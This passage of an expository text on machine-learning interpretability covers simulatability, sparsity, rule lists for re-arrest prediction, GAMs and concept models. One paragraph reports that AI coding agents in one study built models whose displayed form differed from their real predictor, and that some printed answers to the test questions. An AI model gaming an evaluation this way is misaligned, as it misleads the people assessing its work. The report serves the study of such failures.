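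Each handwritten digit in Breiman's comparison was represented by 256 grey-level values. A linear model that computes a separate score for each of the ten possible digits needs 2,560 multiplications to classify one image, or about seven hours' work by hand at ten seconds each. A single tree requires far fewer steps, but Breiman's single trees misclassified almost three times as many digits as his forests. Hardly anyone would do the computation behind that extra accuracy by hand, since a forest of 100 trees with 12 questions per tree would require a person to answer 1,200 questions to classify one digit.

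As tasks become harder, the best model a person can work through within a fixed number of steps falls further behind the best model overall. This gap is approximation error, so more data cannot close it.

Lipton went further, noting that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. That conclusion does not follow for simpler tasks, because a person may be able to apply a rule they would never have found. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature formula predicted ordinary prices more accurately than the people looking at it.

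Those experiments also support the reply that the limit may not make models less accurate when the data is a small table of meaningful features. The two-feature and eight-feature models each explained 82% of the variation in prices, so removing six features barely reduced accuracy. But the larger model was not the best possible eight-feature model, because the researchers gave it the same weights for bathrooms and square footage as the smaller one to keep the two alike. They also had no reason to include a forest or a neural network, either of which might have done better.

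### When a language model does the simulating

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, made a broader comparison on tabular data, but used a language model, GPT-4o, in place of the person. They gave GPT-4o a printed description of a fitted model and asked questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. A model's interpretability score was the share of these tests that GPT-4o passed. They ranked all models by accuracy, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), on 65 data sets, each cut to at most 1,000 cases and 50 features.

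The 16 existing methods showed a clear trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. TabPFN, a neural network for tables, had an average rank of 0.16 (lower is better) but passed only 17% of the tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%, the most of any existing method, and the most interpretable methods ranked between 0.60 and 0.82. This is some evidence that requiring simulatability can worsen predictions even on small tables. But ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a model can rank far behind another whose error is only slightly lower.

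Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents write hundreds of new models, aiming for high scores on both measures. One of these, HingeEBM, reached a rank of 0.19 and passed 71% of the tests, which would nearly eliminate the trade-off. However, HingeEBM prints a single straight-line slope for each feature but predicts with a more precise function that it doesn't show. GPT-4o was therefore reading a simplified version of the model, whereas Lipton's definition requires stepping through every calculation that produces the prediction. Eight of the ten models the researchers examined closely had a display designed separately from the predictor. Some other models printed answers to the test questions, which a second set of hidden tests exposed.

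Using a language model instead of a person as the simulator also changes which models count as interpretable. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM that people usually read as plotted curves, passed only 49% of the tests when printed as text. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could follow the new models. If a newer language model can work through longer formulas, more models will pass and the measured cost of interpretability will fall, even though people understand no more than before.

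Most other work with machine simulators uses "simulatability" differently, to mean how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's output without stepping through its parameters. The usual score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) applied such tests to people and found clear improvements from only two of five explanation methods, each in a limited setting. Because human studies are expensive, researchers have since used models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains a second model with the same architecture as the first to predict the first model's output.

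Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models to predict the answers of 18 language models, including some of the five themselves. A predictor saw a case, such as a patient's details, together with the model's answer, and then predicted its answer to a similar real case that differed in at most two features. It did this once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. Their main score divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

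normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that an explanation achieves. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% adds six of the 20 available points, a normalized gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, for a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the women were in the car's path instead, it had the car swerve into the men.

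Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can help with prediction without reflecting what actually produced the answer.

The gain also depends on who is predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models of different strength predict answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker model's accuracy by 31.5 points on average and the stronger model's by 15.6, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Human participants improved too. The task also affects the gain. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Not All Explanations Simulate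 Equally* (2026) reports only very small gains from rewriting the evidence behind an answer as fluent prose.

A language model can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's labels for new passages, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Always giving the true label would therefore score 50%. Given only a task description and the label names, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method presented words like "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist", while another presented "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence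 for it. Both methods received the same average score.

One remedy is to replace the labels with names such as "Class 0", so that the simulator has to learn their meaning from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean rather than how the classifier behaves. They added a dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden labels, and testing more heavily on cases where the classifier is wrong, since those cases distinguish a simulator that has learned the classifier's behaviour from one that knows the right answer.

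## Models with few parts (sparsity)

Measuring sparsity only requires counting a model's non-zero elements, and two people who agree on what to count will get the same number. This is quicker than testing whether people can work through the model, which takes an experiment whose result depends on who takes part.

The size of a linear model is its number of non-zero coefficients. A model with 200 features and five non-zero coefficients has a size of five, because the other 195 features never affect the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Researchers measure its size by counting either the rules or the conditions inside them. For a decision tree, they usually count the leaves.

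The part of a model used to decide one person's case can be much smaller than the whole model, as with the lender's 12-question tree. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses an applicant who meets every condition on any one of several hundred short lists. A refused applicant needs to see only one list, which may have only two conditions. An approved applicant who wanted the full reason would have to check that none of the lists applied.

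### Putting a price on each part

Researchers like sparsity because a computer can calculate it, and can therefore search for models that have it. Rudin writes the search as one problem, which is to find the model f that minimizes

error(f) + λ × size(f).

Here the error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each part. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. By varying λ, an analyst can plot accuracy against size and see how much each additional part improves accuracy.

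Minimizing a count is hard because each part is either in or out, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. For linear models, a popular shortcut is the lasso, which replaces the count with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It chooses the coefficients b that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|,

where n is the number of training cases, yᵢ is the outcome for case i, xᵢⱼ is that case's value for feature j, and b₀ is a constant. The first term is the average squared error and the second is the penalty.

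An example with one coefficient and λ = 2 shows why the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. If the squared error is (b − 3)², the best choice without a penalty is b = 3, and the penalty reduces it to 2. If the squared error is (b − 0.5)², moving b away from zero increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so b stays at zero and the feature is removed from the model.

The lasso, however, penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values rather than the number of parts. Three coefficients of 0.1 add less to the penalty than one coefficient of 5, although a reader would find the single coefficient simpler. The penalty also depends on units, since measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its coefficient a thousand times larger. Analysts therefore usually rescale the features first.

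Rudin also argues that people can handle only about seven things at once, so a sparse model lets them see how its variables work together. She limits this argument to structured data. A model that used only a few pixels of a photograph would be sparse, but that would not make it easier to understand.

### The same rule has several sizes

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least two of three things: a job, a home and a guarantor. As a linear score, this policy gives one point for each and approves anyone with at least two points, so it has three non-zero coefficients. As a rule list, it has three approval rules with two conditions each (job and home, job and guarantor, home and guarantor), plus a default that refuses everyone else. A decision tree that tests one condition at a time needs six leaves.

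A second lender approves applicants who have either a job and a home, or a guarantor and savings. The table compares the two.

| Count | Two of three | Job and home, or guarantor and savings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves of the tree | 6 | 7 |
| Rules, without the default | 3 | 2 |
| Conditions in the rules | 6 | 4 |
| Non-zero coefficients | 3 | impossible |

The first lender's policy is simpler if we count leaves, but the second lender's is simpler if we count rules. No linear score over the four features can express the second policy. The score would have to reach the threshold for both approved pairs, job with home and guarantor with savings, and fall below it for the refused pairs, job with guarantor and home with savings. This is impossible because both sets of pairs contain the same four features, so their points add up to the same total.

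Researchers sometimes compare the sizes of models by counting different kinds of parts. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) compared their rule lists with a point score for deciding when police should search someone for a weapon. They counted four parameters in the score and three to about five rules in the lists, and concluded that the models were about equally small and interpretable, although reading a rule is different from reading a parameter.

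### The rule list and COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, also produced the short rule list that she compared with COMPAS. The list predicts who will face a new charge within two years. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on people in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Of the 7,214 records, 6,907 had no missing data.

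Their algorithm, CORELS, builds lists from short conditions such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". It extends partial lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score any extension could reach. If that score is worse than the best complete list's so far, it discards the partial list and all its extensions. They estimated that trying every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years, whereas CORELS needed about 36 seconds. On a computer from 1984, when CART was published, CORELS would have needed almost two weeks.

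They set λ to 0.005, so each extra rule had to classify about 31 more people correctly out of the roughly 6,200 in a training set. They repeated the search ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the records for testing. Seven of the ten searches produced these rules, sometimes in a different order:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
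3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three searches added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The size of even this short list depends on what is counted. It has three rules, or four with the default, and five conditions. As a tree in which each question concerns one feature, it has six leaves.

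On average, the ten rule lists predicted about 66.5% of the test cases correctly. COMPAS predicted about 66.0% correctly, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test set to another, so this half-point difference is too small to be meaningful. A list of only two rules, which used age and prior offences but not sex, was about as accurate.

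Angelino and colleagues also ran standard algorithms, including random forests, on the same records, which is a better test of whether complexity helps. None differed significantly from the rule lists in accuracy, so keeping the model very small did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

Every method also got about a third of the cases wrong, so a simple model had little accuracy to lose. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that justice records do not currently support highly accurate predictions. The standard algorithms received only 13 yes-no features, with age and prior offences divided into bands. A forest given exact ages and fuller records might have done better. COMPAS used more information, but its designers relied on surveys and their own expertise and did not fit it to these records.

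The methods did differ on another task, predicting from New York police records whether officers would find a weapon on someone they searched. Logistic regression and two other standard algorithms found the largest share of the weapons, but they flagged the most people who had none. The rule lists found an intermediate share and raised relatively few false alarms. Whether sparsity made the predictions worse therefore depends on how bad it is to miss a weapon compared with searching someone who has none.

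### A benchmark of 216 data sets

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets from a public collection. Nine methods predicted a number on 137 of the data sets, and seven predicted a yes-or-no outcome on the other 79. The test included no black-box models, so the results show how interpretable methods compare with each other but not how much accuracy any of them loses compared with a forest. The researchers also chose to compare sizes only within each kind of model, counting coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees.

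On the numerical tasks, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models were among the least accurate. The lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression without predicting significantly worse. But when Billa and colleagues also let the lasso use squares and products of features, the models became more accurate and had many more terms.

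Symbolic regression fell behind other methods on larger data sets. Its formulas stayed short even when the data could support longer ones, and tripling its time limit on ten of the larger data sets made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method penalises length too heavily. If so, the gap is approximation error, which more data cannot reduce.

The methods had no stable ranking on the yes-or-no tasks. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, one simple probabilistic method did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. Two of the methods built decision trees. One was an ordinary method that works like CART, and the other, GOSDT, searches for the best balance of error and size. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, but they predicted slightly worse and took up to about 100 times longer to train.

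GOSDT's "optimal" trees can predict worse than ordinary ones because GOSDT minimizes a combination of error and size instead of error alone. The settings probably also explain some of the difference in size. Billa and colleagues allowed GOSDT no size penalty below 0.01, whereas they tuned the ordinary trees for accuracy and limited only their depth and the number of cases in a leaf.

Billa and colleagues call the extra training time, as distinct from any loss of accuracy, an "interpretability tax". They allowed at most 300 seconds to train each final model. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, computing time and analysts' time cost less than a flawed model. That might not hold for a company that retrains thousands of models a day.

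### Whether people find shorter rules more convincing

These comparisons assume that smaller models are more interpretable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested one version of that assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* by asking people which of two rules seemed more plausible.

Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss two rules that different algorithms learned from mushroom data. The first is that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The second has five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a single ring, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The short rule is easier to apply, but the researchers thought that rules like the long one looked more convincing.

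The researchers built 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. Most pairs had a shorter and a longer rule that were about equally reliable. Online workers made 1,002 judgments on a five-point scale, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between length and preference, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people favour longer rules. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. For traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01), it was too close to zero to show a preference either way, so people did not favour shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

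Some participants may have misread the word "and". In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with an entry quiz that also tested whether people understood "and" in its logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained, at 0.28, for mushrooms. The quiz also excluded many more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways.

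In a third experiment, people saw rules about films, along with how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They preferred rules that were right more often, but the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences. This could favour long rules in practice, since extra conditions tend to make a rule fit better while leaving fewer cases to support it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves distinguish finding a rule plausible from understanding it. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible. Their experiments measured only whether people accepted rules, and they did not expect those people to know the subjects well. The results therefore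 do not show that longer rules are easier to understand.

The earlier studies they review mostly fit this distinction. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. But Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute. So someone who needs staff to apply a model correctly has a reason to want few parts, but someone who needs doctors to accept it may not.

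### Equally accurate models that tell different stories

Reading a short model as a list of what matters can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose that, after rescaling, every applicant's income equals their savings. A lender could then predict an applicant's credit score as twice the income, twice the savings, or the sum of the two, and get the same answer every time. The lasso penalty is also the same for all three formulas. Choosing the formula with the fewest coefficients rules out the sum, but doesn't decide between income and savings.

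Real features rarely match exactly, so which one the model keeps depends on small chance differences in the data. With a different sample of borrowers, the model might keep savings and drop income. Someone who saw only the first model might conclude that savings have nothing to do with credit, even though the model dropped them only because income already carried the same information.

A similar problem arises with the re-arrest data. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the optimal lists included it. Yet among people who were not charged again, the lists wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Leaving race out of a list therefore does not make its predictions independent of race, but the list is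 at least short enough for a reader to see where the difference could come from.

Sparse models of similar accuracy can also make different predictions for the same person. The two-rule list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the three-rule list predicts a new charge because he is young and male, while the two-rule list predicts no new charge. For a 19-year-old woman with two prior offences, the predictions are reversed.

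Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because an expert can choose the accurate model that makes the most sense, though she notes that other researchers in the field disagree. But the expert's choice does not make the model's explanation true. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists predict but do not identify causes, so a judge cannot learn from either list whether being male contributes to re-arrest. For the 19-year-old man, the choice between two lists of about equal accuracy determines whether the court hears that he is likely to be charged again.

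## Models whose parts each have a meaning (decomposability)

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Even a short model can be unreadable if nobody knows what its parts stand for.

The inputs are the first place where a model can fail to be decomposable. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale, to measure how well people understand them. Respondents rate on a five-point scale how well they understand a feature, its measurement and its relation to the outcome. The researchers applied the questionnaire to data on phone customers who might switch provider and to medical data for predicting whether someone smokes. They had 54 usable respondents, or about 14 ratings per feature. Familiar words did not guarantee a good rating. Hearing in the left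 ear was rated worst among the medical features, probably because respondents did not know the measurement scale.

Rossberg and colleagues tested whether understandable inputs reduce accuracy. They took the ten most informative features in each data set and compared models built on the five that people understood best with models built on the five most informative. With the understandable features, decision trees were 1.5 percentage points less accurate on the phone data and 0.5 points less accurate on the medical data. Random forests were 0.2 points more accurate on the phone data and 0.2 points less accurate on the medical data.

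These losses are small, but the features' average rating also improved by less than half a point. The respondents were volunteers recruited through personal networks, who may understand medical terms better or worse than the people a real model would serve. Understandable inputs also don't make a random forest decomposable, since it still combines the votes of many trees.

### Adding up one curve per feature

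A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the calculation readable too. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g(p) is usually log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With this g, the model is an ordinary logistic regression if every curve is a straight line.

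Caruana and colleagues fitted such curves to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to 0.35 at 86. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If all the other curves contributed zero, a 40-year-old's total would be −2.47, a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old's would be −1.85, a risk of about 14%.

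Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means the feature raises the risk above the baseline. For the same reason, a user can delete a curve without making the predictions too high or too low overall.

A GAM cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The GA²M extension adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, and readers can view each term as a heat map. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and the final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. In the term for age and cancer, cancer raises the risk most for the youngest patients, whereas a GAM would have to add the same amount for cancer at every age.

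Pairs of features make a model harder to read, because each pair's contribution belongs to both features jointly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a GA²M for bike rentals in which a reader has to combine one curve and seven heat maps to learn the effect of the hour. The paper proposes giving a feature several curves and choosing between them with a simple condition. The hour then has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday.

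On the bike data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a GAM and a GA²M. The new models did no worse than a GAM on any of 24 data sets, and 25 people in a user study answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heat maps. However, temperature has one curve for the day and another for the night, so a change of hour can make the prediction jump in a way the hour's own curve doesn't show. The plots mark such jumps with a dotted line.

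### A model with 4,456 terms

The definition of decomposability doesn't limit how many curves a model may have. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. A doctor can inspect any one term, so the model is decomposable. It is not simulatable, because working out a single patient's prediction by hand would take more than 12 hours at ten seconds per term.

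Their remedy is to sort the terms by how much each contributes to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital, the six largest contributions came from four counts of hospital stays and the doses of two drugs. Caruana and colleagues wrote that people can fully "understand" such predictions, and that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient.

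The six terms add up to about 1.5 on the log-odds scale, but raising the risk from the average of 9% to 93% takes about 4.9. A doctor who reads only those six therefore sees less than a third of the increase. The doctor might notice that the patient has been in hospital unusually often, but couldn't check the prediction.

### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

The pneumonia data came from a large project in the mid-1990s that predicted patients' risk of death so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives 0.5.

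Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had been keeping them alive.

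The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew how to remove the asthma pattern, for example by retraining without that feature, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns a network might contain. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma. By their own measurements, this lowered AUC by 0.09 on one data set and about 0.02 on the other.

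Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA²M on the second of these data sets, which had 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier team had not noticed the last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspected were also due to early or intensive treatment. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so it could not have exposed problems with either. A doctor can delete or redraw a suspicious curve in a GA²M.

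The curves also led Caruana and colleagues to a problem in the records. The heart rate curve showed high risk at very low and very high rates but was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When they looked into this, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The people who prepared the data had apparently treated these rates as normal and entered them as zero.

The table gives the AUC of each method on both hospital tasks. LogitBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

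| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On these two tasks, the GA²M was essentially as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on the pneumonia data, so its AUC was probably close to the GA²M's.

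Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage on the pneumonia task because medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands before the model was trained. When Caruana and colleagues gave their GA²M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. Using bands instead of curves may therefore account for much of the predictive performance that the 1990s team gave up for a readable model.

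The asthma pattern also raises these scores, because the asthma patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Redrawing the asthma curve would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit but probably lower its measured accuracy.

### Comparing GAMs with other models

Two medical tasks chosen by a method's developers are a narrow basis for a general claim. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model and tested each on held-out parts of the data, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

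Five of the six researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier comparison of five GAMs with six other models, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their conclusion, like Rudin's claim, is compatible with a GAM losing accuracy on a particular data set, especially one with strong interactions.

Kruschel and colleagues assessed interpretability qualitatively by examining the models' visual output. This approach suits GAMs, because one plot shows a feature's entire effect. A decision tree may split on age in several branches, with a different threshold each time, so a reader has to trace all of those branches to learn how age affects the predictions. Following one patient down the tree is much easier. Billa and colleagues accordingly classify GAMs and linear models as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable. Someone who scored the same models,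 on the same data, by how easily people can work out a prediction might rank a small tree above a GAM.

Billa and colleagues report that two GAMs in Kruschel's comparison were on the frontier between performance and interpretability, meaning that no other GAM beat either of them in one respect without being worse in the other. These were the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from small trees, and IGANN, which uses neural networks. Billa and colleagues also criticise the comparison for leaving out other interpretable methods.

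### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

Even if a GAM predicts as well as a black box, its curves may not be a reliable guide to the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained GAMs on ten data sets with several algorithms and found that the most accurate ones performed similarly but often had different curves. On the Broward County re-arrest records, one GAM showed a strong effect of race, while another of similar accuracy showed none. The GAMs also differed on length of stay, with risk rising steeply in one and not changing in another.

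Some of the disagreement comes from how the algorithms divide credit among correlated features. An explainable boosting machine takes the features in turn and adds a small tree for each, so every feature can account for some of the remaining error. Chang and colleagues built a variant that always chooses the feature that reduces the error most. In that variant, strong features absorb the signal of weaker, correlated ones, whose curves stay nearly flat.

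On the re-arrest data, the variant's overall loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities were from the outcomes, was only 0.5% higher than the original's. It was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans, but these groups were small. A data set on incomes gave firmer evidence. The variant's loss there was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the records listed as "other".

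A GAM with fewer active curves is easier to read, but a reader may wrongly conclude from a flat curve for race that race doesn't matter. Chang, Caruana and colleagues therefore recommend tree-based GAMs that use many features.

They also argue that such models follow the data more closely. In records from intensive care, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, so patients with a value of 332 had a low risk. The tree-based curve dropped sharply at 332. A GAM made of smooth curves could not reproduce the drop, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600.

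In that case, the data showed which curve was wrong. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such easy test for the effect of race.

### Correlated features

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why better training may not settle such disagreements. A GAM fits only the sum of its curves. Suppose again that every loan applicant's income equals their savings. A modeller could add a steep upward slope to the income curve and subtract the same slope from the savings curve without changing any prediction. In the plots, income would then seem to help a great deal and savings to hurt, although neither effect appears separately in the data.

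The problem also arises when features are related but not identical. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the outcome was

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise,

and X₅ was approximately the square of X₃. A curve of the form X₃⁶ can therefore stand in for X₅³. A GAM with the correct features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, had an average error of 0.528 on test data. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error only to 0.539, and the noise alone accounts for about 0.5. An analyst could easily choose the second model and conclude that X₃ directly affects the outcome.

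One remedy is to require each curve to average zero, so that a constant can't be shifted from one curve to another, but this doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. Another is to penalise correlation between the curves' contributions when training a GAM. If two features are identical, the model then has to use only one, and the choice is arbitrary, as in a sparse linear model. In a further simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the correlation between contributions, but the contributions still depended on each other nonlinearly.

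They suggest showing experts several accurate models instead of one. This makes the uncertainty visible but gives the experts more curves to read.

The objection matters more for some uses of the curves than for others. Zhang and colleagues accept that a single well-defined model may be enough for automating decisions, where the main need is predictable behaviour. A curve shows exactly how much a feature contributes to the model's prediction, even when another model with a different curve would predict equally well. So the asthma curve was reliable evidence of how asthma would affect the model's predictions, but medical knowledge was needed to see that asthma itself did not protect patients.

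### Predicting through named concepts

GAMs work best when the features already mean something. A curve for each pixel in a photograph would explain very little, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to detect named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail, and then predicts "cat" from those concepts alone. The final step is often linear, so a reader can see how much each concept counts toward the prediction. A person can also correct a wrongly detected concept and get a new prediction.

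Such a model is decomposable only from the concepts onwards, since the network that detects whiskers is still opaque. It also loses accuracy if the named concepts leave out something useful. Designers can recover that accuracy with a side channel, which passes other information from the image directly to the final step. But that information has no agreed meaning, and the model may come to rely on it instead of the concepts.

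*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it comes only from meaningful units, here the named concepts. A model has functional interpretability if people can understand how it gets from those units to the prediction, as with a linear formula or a set of logic rules.

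A model can have either property without the other. If the side channel contains the answer and a linear formula copies it, a reader can follow the formula but learns nothing about why the answer is "cat". If a neural network predicts from the concepts alone, the reader knows what information the network used but not how the network combined it.

To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra replace its content with something that does not depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same:

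SIS = P(prediction with side channel = prediction without side channel).

A score of 100% means removing the side channel never changes the answer. Lower scores are harder to interpret because predictions can agree by chance. Two unrelated models that each answer "yes" half the time will agree on half of all cases.

The researchers tested several designs on two tasks. The first was to predict whether people in about 200,000 celebrity photographs were labelled male, young or attractive, using other labels such as hair colour as concepts. These concepts lack some of the information needed for the task. The second was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as concepts, which provide all the information needed.

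Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on the digit task, where some of them did not need the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that changed when the side channel was removed. Designs with a neural network as the final step could then add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. On the photographs, the penalty lowered the best linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the model's largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel units to concepts such as grey hair.

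The linear design did much worse on the digits. It was accurate when it relied entirely on the side channel but very inaccurate when it relied on the concepts. The model decides separately for each possible total whether the answer is yes. For a total of 7, it must accept 3 and 4 in either order but reject 3 and 3 as well as 4 and 4. No linear score can do this, just as none could express the lender's policy of approving applicants who have either a job and a home or a guarantor and savings. The side channel gets around this by supplying combinations of digits that the formula can't express.

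A simpler final step can therefore make a model depend more on information that nobody can interpret. A study that requires functional interpretability and then compares models at equal accuracy may favour models with less representation interpretability.

The conflict can be avoided. One design applies logic rules to the concepts, and rules can express combinations that a linear score cannot. At first it did no better on the digits, because training failed to find suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, the model became almost perfectly accurate while hardly using its side channel. The earlier loss of accuracy came from the search for rules, not from the requirement that the model be interpretable.

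## What can be proved about a model and its training (algorithmic transparency)

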